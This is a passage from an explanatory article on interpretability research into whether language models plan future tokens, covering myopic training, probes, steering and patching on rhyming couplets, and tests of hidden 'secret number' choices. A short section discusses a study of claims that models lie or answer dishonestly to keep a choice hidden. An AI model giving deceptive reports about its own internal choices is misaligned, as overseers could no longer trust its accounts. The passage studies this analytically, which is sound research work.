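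A more recent method is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A Jacobian is a matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens identifies the concepts that activations are "poised to verbalize" by averaging each activation's causal effect on eventual outputs over many contexts. A word that ranks high need not be the next token, and its rank reflects an average tendency rather than a prediction that it will appear in this particular reply. To test look-ahead with the lens, an experimenter would record its top word before that word appears, count how often the word follows within a stated distance, and compare the result with that of a method that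 uses only the text.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Even when the gain is real, it doesn't explain why the information is there. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. Under pre-caching, the network computes something at one position that is useless for the next token but helps with later ones. Under the breadcrumbs explanation, the network computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help with later tokens too. For instance, the topic of a sentence about a football match helps predict both the next word and later ones.

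Training can produce pre-caching because of how it adjusts the weights. The loss at position $j$ measures how poorly the network predicted the token there. That prediction depends on the states at earlier positions, which attention reads, so the gradient of the loss flows back into the computation at those positions. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as used at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$, the full gradient is

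$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ train a position to improve its own prediction, and those with $j > i$ train it to improve later predictions. Myopic training removes the second group, so errors at later positions no longer affect what earlier positions learn to compute. Later positions can still attend to earlier ones and learn to use their information. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching contributes.

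Wu and colleagues first built a task that a small network can hardly solve without pre-caching. At each position the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The correct output is

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is 0, the network only has to copy its input, but when the switch is 1, it needs the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers. A two-layer transformer can do this if the first layer computes $\sin(10x_n)$ at every position and the second adds up the ten stored results. Without stored results, one layer has to compute all ten sines and their sum.

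The ordinary models reached losses of 0.003 to 0.096 on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.26. The myopic models' losses were 0.97 to 1.26, so they learned little or nothing. The gap held even at $p = 0.01$, where any given sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed. A linear probe could also read $\sin(10x_n)$ from the ordinary models after the first layer. The probe could not have computed the sine from $x_n$, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear relationship. Choosing a target that the probe cannot compute is a strong control when the experimenter designs the task, but it is harder to arrange for ordinary text.

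For ordinary text, Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on passages of 64 tokens:

| Version | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic training, reading the ordinary model's past states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12. Access to earlier tokens lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model gets about 94% of that reduction without pre-caching. But the small gap shows only that a model could do nearly as well without pre-caching. The ordinary model may still pre-cache and predict the next token less accurately as a result. The third row tests this by giving a new model the ordinary model's past states and training it to predict only the next token. Its loss was just 0.02 lower, so GPT-2 evidently gives up little accuracy on the next token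 to prepare for later ones.

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters in both ways. The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters up, and they conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the largest models. These runs started from weights already trained in the ordinary way, so their gaps are not directly comparable with GPT-2's.

The gap must depend on the kind of text and the network's architecture as well as on model size. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny GPT-2-like models on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is more than six times the gap in the much larger GPT-2. One possible reason for the larger gap is that some useful computations need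 two attention steps in succession, with the first preparing information for the second. Rofin and colleagues found that myopic models could not learn a test task of this kind.

### Whether look-ahead comes from pre-caching

Rofin and colleagues add a third source of apparently useless information, which they call circuit sharing. A network uses the same weights at every position, so if it computes a feature where that helps predict the next token, it will tend to compute the feature even where it has no immediate use. They found evidence of this in a network trained on the board game Othello. Its activations encoded the state of even the squares that had no effect on the legal next moves, though less accurately than that of other squares. They traced the training signal behind these representations to both pre-caching and circuit sharing, and found no clear contribution from predicting the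 immediate next move.

Tracing the signal this way requires repeating the whole training run, which is too expensive for a large model. For Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues used a measure that needs only the finished network. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, removed one feature at position $i$, and recorded how far the prediction of each following token changed. If $D_j$ is the change for the token at position $j$, measured as a KL divergence, then

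$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} D_j}{D_{i+1}}$$

Suppose removing a feature changes the next-token prediction by 0.02 and the three predictions after it by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02, with no effect after that. $Q$ is 0.06/0.02, or 3, so the feature matters more to the later tokens combined than to the next one. A high $Q$ suggests pre-caching, while a low one suggests that the feature mainly serves the next-token prediction.

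They then trained linear readers to predict tokens up to five places ahead, and measured how closely each feature's direction lined up with the directions the readers used most. Features with a higher $Q$ tended to line up less closely at every distance, whereas they should line up best if pre-caching were the main source of look-ahead. The features most useful for predicting later tokens tended to be those that mainly helped predict the next one, as expected under the breadcrumbs explanation.

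This is the best available evidence on where short-range look-ahead comes from, but $Q$ is a ratio, so a feature can score high merely because it hardly affects the next token. $Q$ also describes only the finished network and may not reflect how the feature arose in training. The readers were linear and predicted only a few tokens ahead, so the result is weak evidence about plans for a whole reply.

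The result is also compatible with the growing myopia gap in the Pythia models. Features with very high or very low $Q$ were more often related to code and other formal structure. A feature that records an open bracket, for example, could help the network much later without indicating which token comes three positions later. Pre-caching can therefore lower the loss while adding little to what these readers detect.

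### How far ahead the information reaches

A reader's accuracy at different distances is a poor guide to how quickly information fades, because some targets are harder to predict than others. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, estimate mutual information instead. They first train a separate network to compress a large set of activations into one code from a fixed list. One code, $A$, summarises everything the model computed over the prompt in all layers but the last. Another, $B_\tau$, summarises the final-layer state from which the model picks a token $\tau$ steps after the first one it generates. Counting how often pairs of codes occur together gives

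$$I(A; B_\tau) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\, \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

They divide each value by the largest one in the same experiment, because the absolute values depend on the compression.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-3 Small architecture on their own tasks. One task was to continue sentences from an artificial grammar, in which nearby tokens strongly constrain each other. The information was highest for the first generated token and fell to about a fifth of that ten tokens later. It fell just as rapidly in a model with 0.3 billion parameters.

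Path-finding gave a different pattern. The prompt listed the connections of a random graph in random order, and the model had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On paths with two intermediate nodes, the prompt computation contained more information about the second than about the first. On paths with four intermediate nodes, the information stayed comparatively high along the whole path. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models work backwards from the goal.

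In graphs with two correct paths, the prompt computation contained more information about the correct path the model did not write than about an incorrect decoy. For models with ordinary training, the ratio was 7.6 on short paths and 1.45 on long ones. The prompt computation can therefore contain information about both a later output and an alternative that the model never writes, so finding information about an output is not evidence that the model has committed to it.

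These measurements are averages over a dataset, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. In the path-finding task, the text itself restricts the last intermediate node to those connected to the goal. Compressing the raw prompt in the same way would help separate the effect of this restriction from what the network worked out. The difference between the two tasks still shows that a planning horizon measured on one kind of text can't be assumed to hold for the model in general.

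### Predicting properties of a whole reply

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict six properties of an entire reply from the state that produces its first token. The properties were the reply's length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal that appears in a story, the option chosen after an explanation, whether an answer is correct, and whether the model's verdict on a statement matches the facts. The probes were small networks with one hidden layer. They were tested on four assistant models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base models, all of which generated replies with greedy decoding.

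The predicted lengths and numbers of reasoning steps correlated strongly with the actual values in the assistant models, and less strongly in the base models. The probes predicted the other four properties better than a random baseline. They also worked on a second dataset for the same task, though less accurately, so they had not just memorised one set of prompts. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan part of their reply as soon as they have processed the prompt.

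A random baseline is too weak to support that conclusion. Someone who read only the prompt could also beat chance, by predicting a long reply to a request for a detailed essay or an error on a hard exam question. The scores for correctness and factual agreement were about equally high in all but the first few layers, as one would expect if the probe were picking up the topic or difficulty of the question. Success on a second dataset doesn't rule this out, because detailed requests get long replies there too.

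Accuracy also changed as the model wrote its reply. For story animals and answer correctness, the probes did well at the start, worse in the middle and better again near the end. Dong and colleagues interpret this as an initial plan followed by a more local phase. But they trained the probes on prompt states, so some of the dip may come from applying the probes to a kind of state they were not trained on.

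Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal test and added an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. They kept the cases with the four most common animals, which usually left at least 600, and trained a probe to predict the animal from the state at the last prompt token. With Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original experiment, the probe reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. F1 is close to accuracy when the classes are balanced, and guessing among four animals would give about 0.25. The probe came close to 0.6 with Qwen3-8B but stayed below 0.5 with several other Qwen3 models.

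They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and copied the second prompt's activations at the last token into the first run, at every layer. In every model tested, the reply contained the second prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change. The copying had an effect more often in Llama-3-8B than in the other models. Hanna and Ameisen also note that the sentences before the animal were generic. A "small, curious" creature could be almost anything, so the model could write those sentences before selecting an animal.

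The failed patches are strong evidence that the state at the last prompt token does not determine the animal. Earlier positions still could, because the patches left their cache entries in place. Any word in a story about a pond, for instance, could make a duck more likely, and a probe at the last token would detect that tendency without identifying its cause.

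## Testing whether an encoded future word causes anything

Changing a later word by editing an internal state is stronger evidence that the state causes the word than any probe can give. But the edit alone doesn't show whether the state also shaped the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen therefore use the term "latent planning" only when an internal representation of a later word both causes that word (forward planning) and shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning). Researchers have tested for both with rhyming couplets and with the choice between "a" and "an".

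### The two conditions

Suppose a model has processed $n$ tokens and one of its internal states represents a word $t$. Forward planning requires that this representation cause the model to output $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k > 1$. Backward planning requires that the same representation also cause the model to output words before $t$ that prepare for it.

Hanna and Ameisen give the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent Austin as early as the token "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from outputting "Austin" two tokens later. Together, these would be evidence of forward planning. There would also be backward planning only if the representation helped produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

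Being able to read a future word from a hidden state isn't enough to meet either condition, because both are claims about causes. Editing the state can test them. But an edit shows what the trained network does with the state, not why training produced it, so it can't distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs.

### The test in order

Couplets suit this test because the first line restricts the last word of the second line but leaves the words before it open. The experimenter starts by finding a candidate representation. The crudest candidate is the whole residual stream at one position. A steering vector is more selective. To make one, the experimenter averages the states from many first lines that end in one sound, does the same for another sound, and adds a multiple of the difference to the state $h$ of a new line:

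$$h' = h + 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{-ight}} - \bar h_{\text{-ing}})$$

The most selective method uses a transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce an MLP's output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more probable.

The next step is to remove or replace the candidate before the second line begins. As a control, the experimenter makes an edit of the same kind with random features or with a state from an unrelated sentence. The model then writes many second lines with and without the edit, and the forward effect is

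$$F = P(\text{new rhyme} \mid \text{edit}) - P(\text{new rhyme} \mid \text{no edit})$$

A large $F$ is weak evidence of planning when the edit is at the rhyme word, and better evidence when the edit is at a later position, such as the line break. Suppose the first line ends in "fright" and the experimenter replaces the state at that word with the state for "fear". The rhyme will change even if the model plans nothing and only attends back to the rhyme word when the second line is about to end. In the earliest layers, this edit is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt.

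The last step is to check whether the words before the rhyme change to fit it. An edited state can influence the final word directly, through its cache entries, or indirectly, through the words that the model has written since. To isolate the indirect route, the experimenter deletes the last word of each second line, removes the first line and the edit, and lets the model finish what remains:

$$B = P(\text{new rhyme} \mid \text{words from edited runs}) - P(\text{new rhyme} \mid \text{words from unedited runs})$$

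In one example, the first line ended in "a bird's wing", and Google's Gemma 2 9B continued it with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With a steering vector for "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words "bathed in a golden" suggest "light" as the next word, while "where true joy will" hardly suggests any particular word. Showing that the words changed isn't enough, since almost any disturbance changes some of them.

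### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Hanna and Ameisen based their conditions on a 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which Ameisen also worked on. Lindsey's team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". With greedy decoding, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise, with features for sound and meaning combining only at the last word. They used a transcoder with 30 million features to trace "rabbit" back through the network, and found important steps at the line break, before the second line began. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then supported other features that raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

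This account came from a substitute network in which the transcoder replaced the MLPs, so the researchers tested it by editing Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku ended the line with other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. They also suppressed the features for both candidate words and added a feature for "green" taken from another poem, trying this edit at one token after another. The edit affected the last word only when they made it at the line break.

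Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the words before the rhyme. The line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison. Tracing back from "like" in the original line, the researchers found that the same "rabbit" features promoted a group of features that are active before comparisons. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. For example, a first line about moonlight was followed by "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

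The 70% success rate is strong evidence of forward planning, because few of these lines would have ended in "green" or "rabbit" without the injection, and the injected words often broke the rhyme. The evidence of backward planning is a traced example and some sample lines, with no measurement like $B$. A line about "the path of a lone white rabbit" leads up to its last word, but "who tried to be helpful and green" barely does. One of the lines listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature probably carries some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

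It's also unclear how often Haiku plans without an injection. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the transcoder missed these features or Haiku did not plan. The token-by-token test used features for whole words, so it doesn't rule out that later tokens also read the sound directly from the end of the first line. Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment.

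### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested a much shorter plan in Qwen3. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", and the model has to choose the article before it outputs the noun. The test set had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 needed "a" and 105 needed "an". A model that always chose "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they reported recall for each article, which is how often the model chose that article when it was needed.

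All the Qwen3 models had a recall above 0.8 for "a", and the two smallest (0.6B and 1.7B parameters) chose "a" every time. Recall for "an" rose gradually in the 4B and 8B models and passed 0.8 only at 14B. Most of the smaller models usually produced the intended noun when the prompt included the correct article, so failure to find the noun doesn't fully explain their errors. In a similar test that used subtraction problems to compare "is" and "are", small models subtracted correctly but wrote "there are 1 dog".

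Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find features for the planned noun at the token "is". They counted a feature as a planning feature if it promoted the noun, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They set these features to zero in cases the model had got right, and multiplied them by five in cases it had got wrong. Zeroing them lowered the probability of a correct "an", and boosting them raised it sharply, including in the 4B and 8B models. Neither edit had much effect where the correct article was "a", probably because the models tend to predict "a" anyway. Boosting an equal number of random features did not help.

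A noun feature could promote "an" without any planning if its output vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the one for "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the planning features while holding all the model's other features at their original values, so the boost could affect the scores only directly. The effect was much weaker, and the boost now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passed through intermediate features, including some that promote "a" or "an".

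Alternatively, the model may treat "an accountant" as a single stored phrase. This seems less likely for "there is 1 dog", where the models also had planning features and responded similarly to edits. The results were weaker in Spanish, where recall of the feminine article "la" never exceeded 0.6 and the models had few planning features.

Hanna and Ameisen measured the effect of these edits on the article, which tests backward planning more directly than forward planning. The evidence that the features affect the noun comes from a separate experiment, in which they boosted the same features in the middle of children's stories. The models often went on to output the noun, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. In the original task, the model computes both the noun features and the choice of article at "is". The plan can therefore influence the article without passing through the cache, and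 nobody has shown that the model later reads the noun from the cache entries at "is" instead of working it out again.

### Couplets in Qwen3

To test a longer plan, Hanna and Ameisen used Qwen3-32B to generate 985 first lines on 43 topics, then had each model complete them with greedy decoding. The 14B model produced a strict rhyme about 60% of the time.

The larger models mostly found the rhyme by looking back at the first line only partway through the second. Given the first line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", Qwen3-14B wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Around the middle of the second line, features that signal the approaching end of a line directed attention back to the end of the first line. This brought features for the sound "-ayed" forward and eventually produced "laid". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the end-of-line signal early in the second line, the rhyme came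 more than two tokens too soon in all but the smallest model. Suppressing the signal cut the share of couplets that rhymed from 100% to below 20% in the larger models.

Researchers tested for planning by suppressing the sound features at the end of the first line and strengthening those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a moderately strong effect on the later line, given that these models often fail to rhyme even without an edit.

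The words before the rhyme also changed. In the 8B and 14B models, the edited lines departed from the originals sooner than lines sampled at temperature 1 did. But the new words did not fit the new rhyme any better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and edited lines and had the model complete both with the edit still in place. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases.

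Hanna and Ameisen found a few signs of planning over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, a Qwen3-14B feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active before the word appeared. When they strengthened such features in children's stories, the model sometimes wrote whole phrases that lead up to the word, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". But even at 14B, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent up to it, and adapted the preceding words to fit it.

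### Readable in three families, used in one model

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared what probes could read at the line break with what the model used there. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the final word of the second line, and tested them on 200 more.

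The final word came an average of about eight tokens after the line break. At that distance in ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. In couplets, the largest model of each family had a clear signal at the line break, stronger than at the first word of the next line. In Gemma-3, the gap between these two positions grew from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. Ma and Rui point out that the line break may contain this information only because it attended to the rhyme word, and that later steps may not read it.

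They then took prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the state at one position from one prompt to the other. They counted how often the second line rhymed with the word in the prompt the state was copied from. The table gives the percentages when they replaced the state at every layer.

| Model | Rhyme word replaced | Line break replaced |
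|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3 70B, the rhyme could be read from the model's state at the line break, but replacing that state had almost no effect. Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on that position.

Replacing one layer at a time showed how the information moved in Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers. In the early layers, a change at the rhyme word redirected the rhyme, but a change at the line break did not. Around layer 30, the effect at the rhyme word fell sharply and the effect at the line break rose, reaching 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. The comma between the two positions had almost no effect at any layer.

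To find which attention heads carry the information to the line break, the researchers ranked heads by how strongly the line break attended to the rhyme word. They then ran the original prompt with only the rhyme word's state replaced, recorded the top heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. Five heads in layers 28 and 30 redirected 57% of the rhymes, about 90% of the 63% redirected by replacing the whole state. Random heads redirected none. In a simpler version of the test, the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect, so the information evidently travels through several heads together.

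The evidence for a handoff is good, but its size is uncertain because the patching used only five pairs of prompts. The 95% interval for the 63% peak runs from 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui got the 90% figure with five heads, the best of the head counts they tried. With fifteen heads it fell to 32%, so the 90% probably overstates the effect somewhat. The prompts already contained the first few words of the second line, and Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their experiment tests forward planning but not backward planning.

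### How far the studies disagree

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters between ten rhyme families (sets of words that rhyme). Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and did not work in Llama 3.1 8B.

The two studies agree on the location of the rhyme in the models they both tested. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2 9B, so their finding of a single exception does not conflict with that model's success in the other study. Ma and Rui also repeated their test with steering vectors and got the same pattern in the largest model of each family, so the choice of intervention doesn't explain the differences between models.

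Size alone can't explain the pattern, since steering worked at the line break in Gemma 2 9B but patching there failed in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3 70B. How a model splits text into tokens might contribute. Qwen3 and Llama-3 treat a comma and the line break after it as one token, while Gemma-3 separates them. But the smaller Gemma-3 models also separate them and don't use the line break. The deciding factor is probably something in how each model was trained, which neither study identifies.

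A comparison of single features is evidence of a real difference between models. Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that was active on words rhyming with "night" and at the line break after such a word, but not at the end of the second line, where no further rhyme was due. The corresponding feature in Llama 3.1 8B was active on the rhyming words but not at the line break.

The disagreement over backward planning is more serious. Maar and colleagues removed each first line and the last word of each second line, then let the model complete the second line. All 23 models produced a word from the intended rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written while the model was steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal and present from 1 billion parameters, whereas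 Hanna and Ameisen found little of it even at 14 billion.

Much of this difference probably comes from the measures. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the edit in place while the model finished the line, so the model could still look up the rhyme directly. A weak hint from the intervening words might therefore have made no visible difference. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so any hint had to come from those words, which makes their test more sensitive. Their steering vectors also replaced everything that differed on average between two sets of lines, while Hanna and Ameisen edited only the sound features their search rules found, and those rules missed some.

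The more sensitive test can also give a false positive. Many first lines ending in "-ight" are about night or light, so a second line on the same subject may lead to "night" even if the model hasn't planned the rhyme. Steering reduces this problem because the first line then comes from a different rhyme family, but the steering vector may encode some of the subject as well as the sound.

The results are consistent with each other if the models adapt the last few words of the line to the rhyme and little before that. Qwen3-14B's phrase "in the night" is an example. Maar and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 9B, the heads carrying the rhyme usually affected the output only at certain positions towards the end of the line. A short phrase like "in the night" would be enough to beat chance in their test, but would be easy to miss in a test of whether the whole line fits.

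The evidence for universal forward planning is weaker. In most models it comes from steering at the rhyme word, which would give the same result if the model looked up the rhyme only when it needed it. Maar and colleagues also steered answers to questions, and in all 23 models the choice of "a" or "an" shifted towards the article that fits the new noun. But their vectors came from questions whose answers took different articles, so a vector could have promoted the article directly rather than through the noun.

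They controlled for a related problem in Gemma 3 27B. In one question, there were seven keys, four were lost, and the model had to continue from "Now there". Steering towards an answer of one made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. If the steering had changed the number only by changing the verb, adding "is" to the prompt should also have produced "1", but it never did. The steering vector therefore influenced the number in another way. But this question was unusually easy to steer. Across the test questions whose answer was three, steering produced "1" only 9% of the time.

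### What the weights and the cache each supply

A model can rhyme "fright" with "night" only if its weights supply the sound of "fright" and a set of words that rhyme with it. Whether the second line ends in "night" or "appear" depends on the preceding text, which affects the ending through the cached states at the rhyme word or the line break.

Maar and colleagues traced this division in Gemma 2 9B. After a first line ending in "reddish brick", the model favoured a second line ending in "every trick", and steering at the line break changed this to "sun and rain". Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, attended to the rhyme word and the line break throughout the second line. Copying only their outputs from the steered run into the unsteered one raised the margin of the new continuation over the old from −2.6 to 4.61 nats, compared with 5.48 under full steering. This recovered 0.89 of the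 steering effect, and the other three couplets they analysed gave 0.59 to 0.93. The MLP weights in layers 30 to 39 then turned the rhyme sound, which the heads had retrieved from the cache, into particular words.

A model may also hold the rhyme in more than one place. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to only the rhyme word or only the line break in Gemma 3 27B, the model still rhymed well, but it failed when they blocked both. Like the conclusions Li found at punctuation marks, the rhyme at the line break is an extra copy in a convenient position, and the model can still use the original entry at the rhyme word. This may be why replacing the state at the line break in the same model redirected only about two-thirds of the rhymes.

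The cache's contents before the second line begins also differ between models. In Haiku, the cache held candidate words, and strengthening one could make the model choose it, while in the open models it mostly held a rhyme sound. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two Gemma models towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme with each other. Steering changed the probability of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, less than it could when steering between rhyme families. In these models, the cached state narrows the ending to a rhyme family, and the choice within that family depends largely on the second line as the model writes it.

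## Testing whether a model holds a choice it has not written down

A planned rhyme eventually appears in the text, so researchers can compare it with the state they read or edited earlier, but a secret choice may never appear. When a user asks a chatbot to think of a number between 1 and 10 without saying it, the chatbot usually replies that it has one. If the user later asks for the number, the answer doesn't show that the number was there before the question. A short argument rules out any hidden number that differs between runs with the same text, but testing for other possible kinds of unwritten content takes experiments.

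### Runs with the same text are in the same state

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes the argument as part of a study of claims that models lie. A user tells the model to choose a number secretly and respond only with "DONE", and the model responds "DONE". Every run of the game now has the same text and, with the same weights, the same cache. The user then asks which number the model chose, and the program samples the answer at a temperature above 0. One run gives 7 and another gives 3. The two runs were identical until the program drew the answer token, so the answers can't be reports of different earlier choices.

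Suppose the state after "DONE" did hold a number $N$. It would be a function of the cache, and the cache is a function of the weights and the text:

$$N = h(C_t) = h(g(W;\, x_1,\dots,x_t))$$

Nothing on the right-hand side changes from run to run, so $N$ can't change either. Choosing evenly among ten numbers takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of randomness. Token sampling is the only random step in generation, and a reply that is always "DONE" supplies no bits.

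Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. Greedy decoding doesn't prevent this mistake, because a model that answers 7 every time may still have worked out the 7 only after processing the question, which is new text. Rounding can also make supposedly identical runs differ slightly, so the safest method is to save the state after "DONE" once and start every continuation from that copy, as Shkolnikov did.

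### Choices that the argument allows

A model's state after "DONE" could contain the same number, such as 7, in every run. That choice would be unwritten and still compatible with the argument. To test for this, an experimenter can start many branches from the saved state and ask which number it is, whether it is odd, or whether it is 7. Answers that conflict between branches count against a held number. Agreement is weaker evidence for one, because a model with a strong preference for 7 could choose it again in each branch.

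Swapping cache entries would help distinguish a stored 7 from a recomputed one. If two prompts that differ in one early word lead to different numbers under greedy decoding, the experimenter can copy the cache entries for "DONE" from the first run into the second. If the second run then gives the first run's number, the copied entries contain something that selects it. Huang and Liu's edit that changed 17 to 15 passed through the cache, but they had introduced the difference themselves.

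A choice can also depend on the wording of the reply. Suppose the model may answer freely, and the program samples "Got it!" in half the runs and "Okay, I have one." in the other half. These runs have different text, so their states differ, and the first reply could lead to 7 and the second to 3. The experimenter can measure this by saving many replies $R$, asking for the number $N$ in many branches from each, and computing

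$$I(R; N) = H(N) - H(N \mid R)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty in bits. If the answers vary as much after one fixed reply as they do overall, the wording carries nothing. Two equally common replies can carry at most one bit, which is enough to choose between two numbers but not among ten. Even a choice that depends entirely on the wording is hidden only from people who can't run the model. Anyone with the weights could recover it from the transcript.

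### Why the yes-answers should not just sum to one

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, tested 17 models without looking at their internal states. They gave each model a conversation in which it had already said it had thought of an integer from 1 to 10. They asked whether the number was 1, and repeated this 200 times. They did the same for each of the other nine numbers in separate runs, and added up the ten rates of "yes". If someone picks a number and answers honestly, the rates should sum to one.

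Most of the sums were far from 1, and seven were exactly 0. The highest was 1.195, for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The smallest Llama 3.1 model scored 0.980, and one version of GPT-4o scored 1.085. (The published table gives −0.005 for o1-Mini, which must be an error because a sum of frequencies can't be negative.) The models said "yes" most often to 7.

Huang and colleagues treat a sum closer to one as better performance. But the sum can be one when the model has no number. Suppose it says "yes" to each of the ten numbers with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The sum is exactly one, yet the chance that a full set of ten questions gets exactly one "yes" is

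$$10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^9 \approx 0.39$$

In 35% of such sets every answer is "no", and in 26% the model says "yes" to two or more numbers.

The models started every run from the same scripted text, so a number held in that state would have to be the same one each time. The yes-rate would be about 1 for that number and about 0 for the rest. Yes-rates that sum to one but are spread over several numbers are therefore evidence against a held number. People who play this game many times should produce such a spread even if they hold a number in each game, because they choose again each time.

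The same version of GPT-4o also shows how little its score of 1.085 means. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with other ranges:

| Range | Sum of yes-rates |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2.180 |
| 1 to 5 | 1.600 |
| 1 to 7 | 0.920 |
| 1 to 9 | 2.025 |
| 1 to 10 | 1.085 |
| 1 to 20 | 0.080 |
| 1 to 30 | 0 |

A model that held one number would score about one in every row. This model evidently became less likely to say "yes" as the range grew, and its score happened to pass one as it fell.

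A sum of 0 is not conclusive, because the prompt told the model not to say the number, and a model that had one could answer "no" to every guess to keep it secret. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong sum could also come from dishonest answers, though they think this is unlikely.

In a second game, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing that object with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 trials, and the smaller GPT-4o-Mini did so in all 200. The contradictions came most often after 20 to 40 questions.

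In this game, unlike the number game, the earlier answers stay in the text. A model that hasn't chosen an object can avoid contradictions by checking each new answer against the old ones, so GPT-4o's 27 successes don't show that it had chosen one. The failures are also hard to interpret, because a model with "bicycle" written in its prompt might also contradict itself during 250 comparisons of weight, hardness and density. Huang and colleagues don't report a control for this.

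A number trick in the same study has a different flaw. The model had to think of four numbers and carry out a series of steps on them that always leaves two equal numbers, but it can pass by saying 7 twice. DeepSeek-R1 did best, giving equal numbers in 59 of 150 trials, and its answer was 7 in 48 of those.

### Hangman with several possible endings

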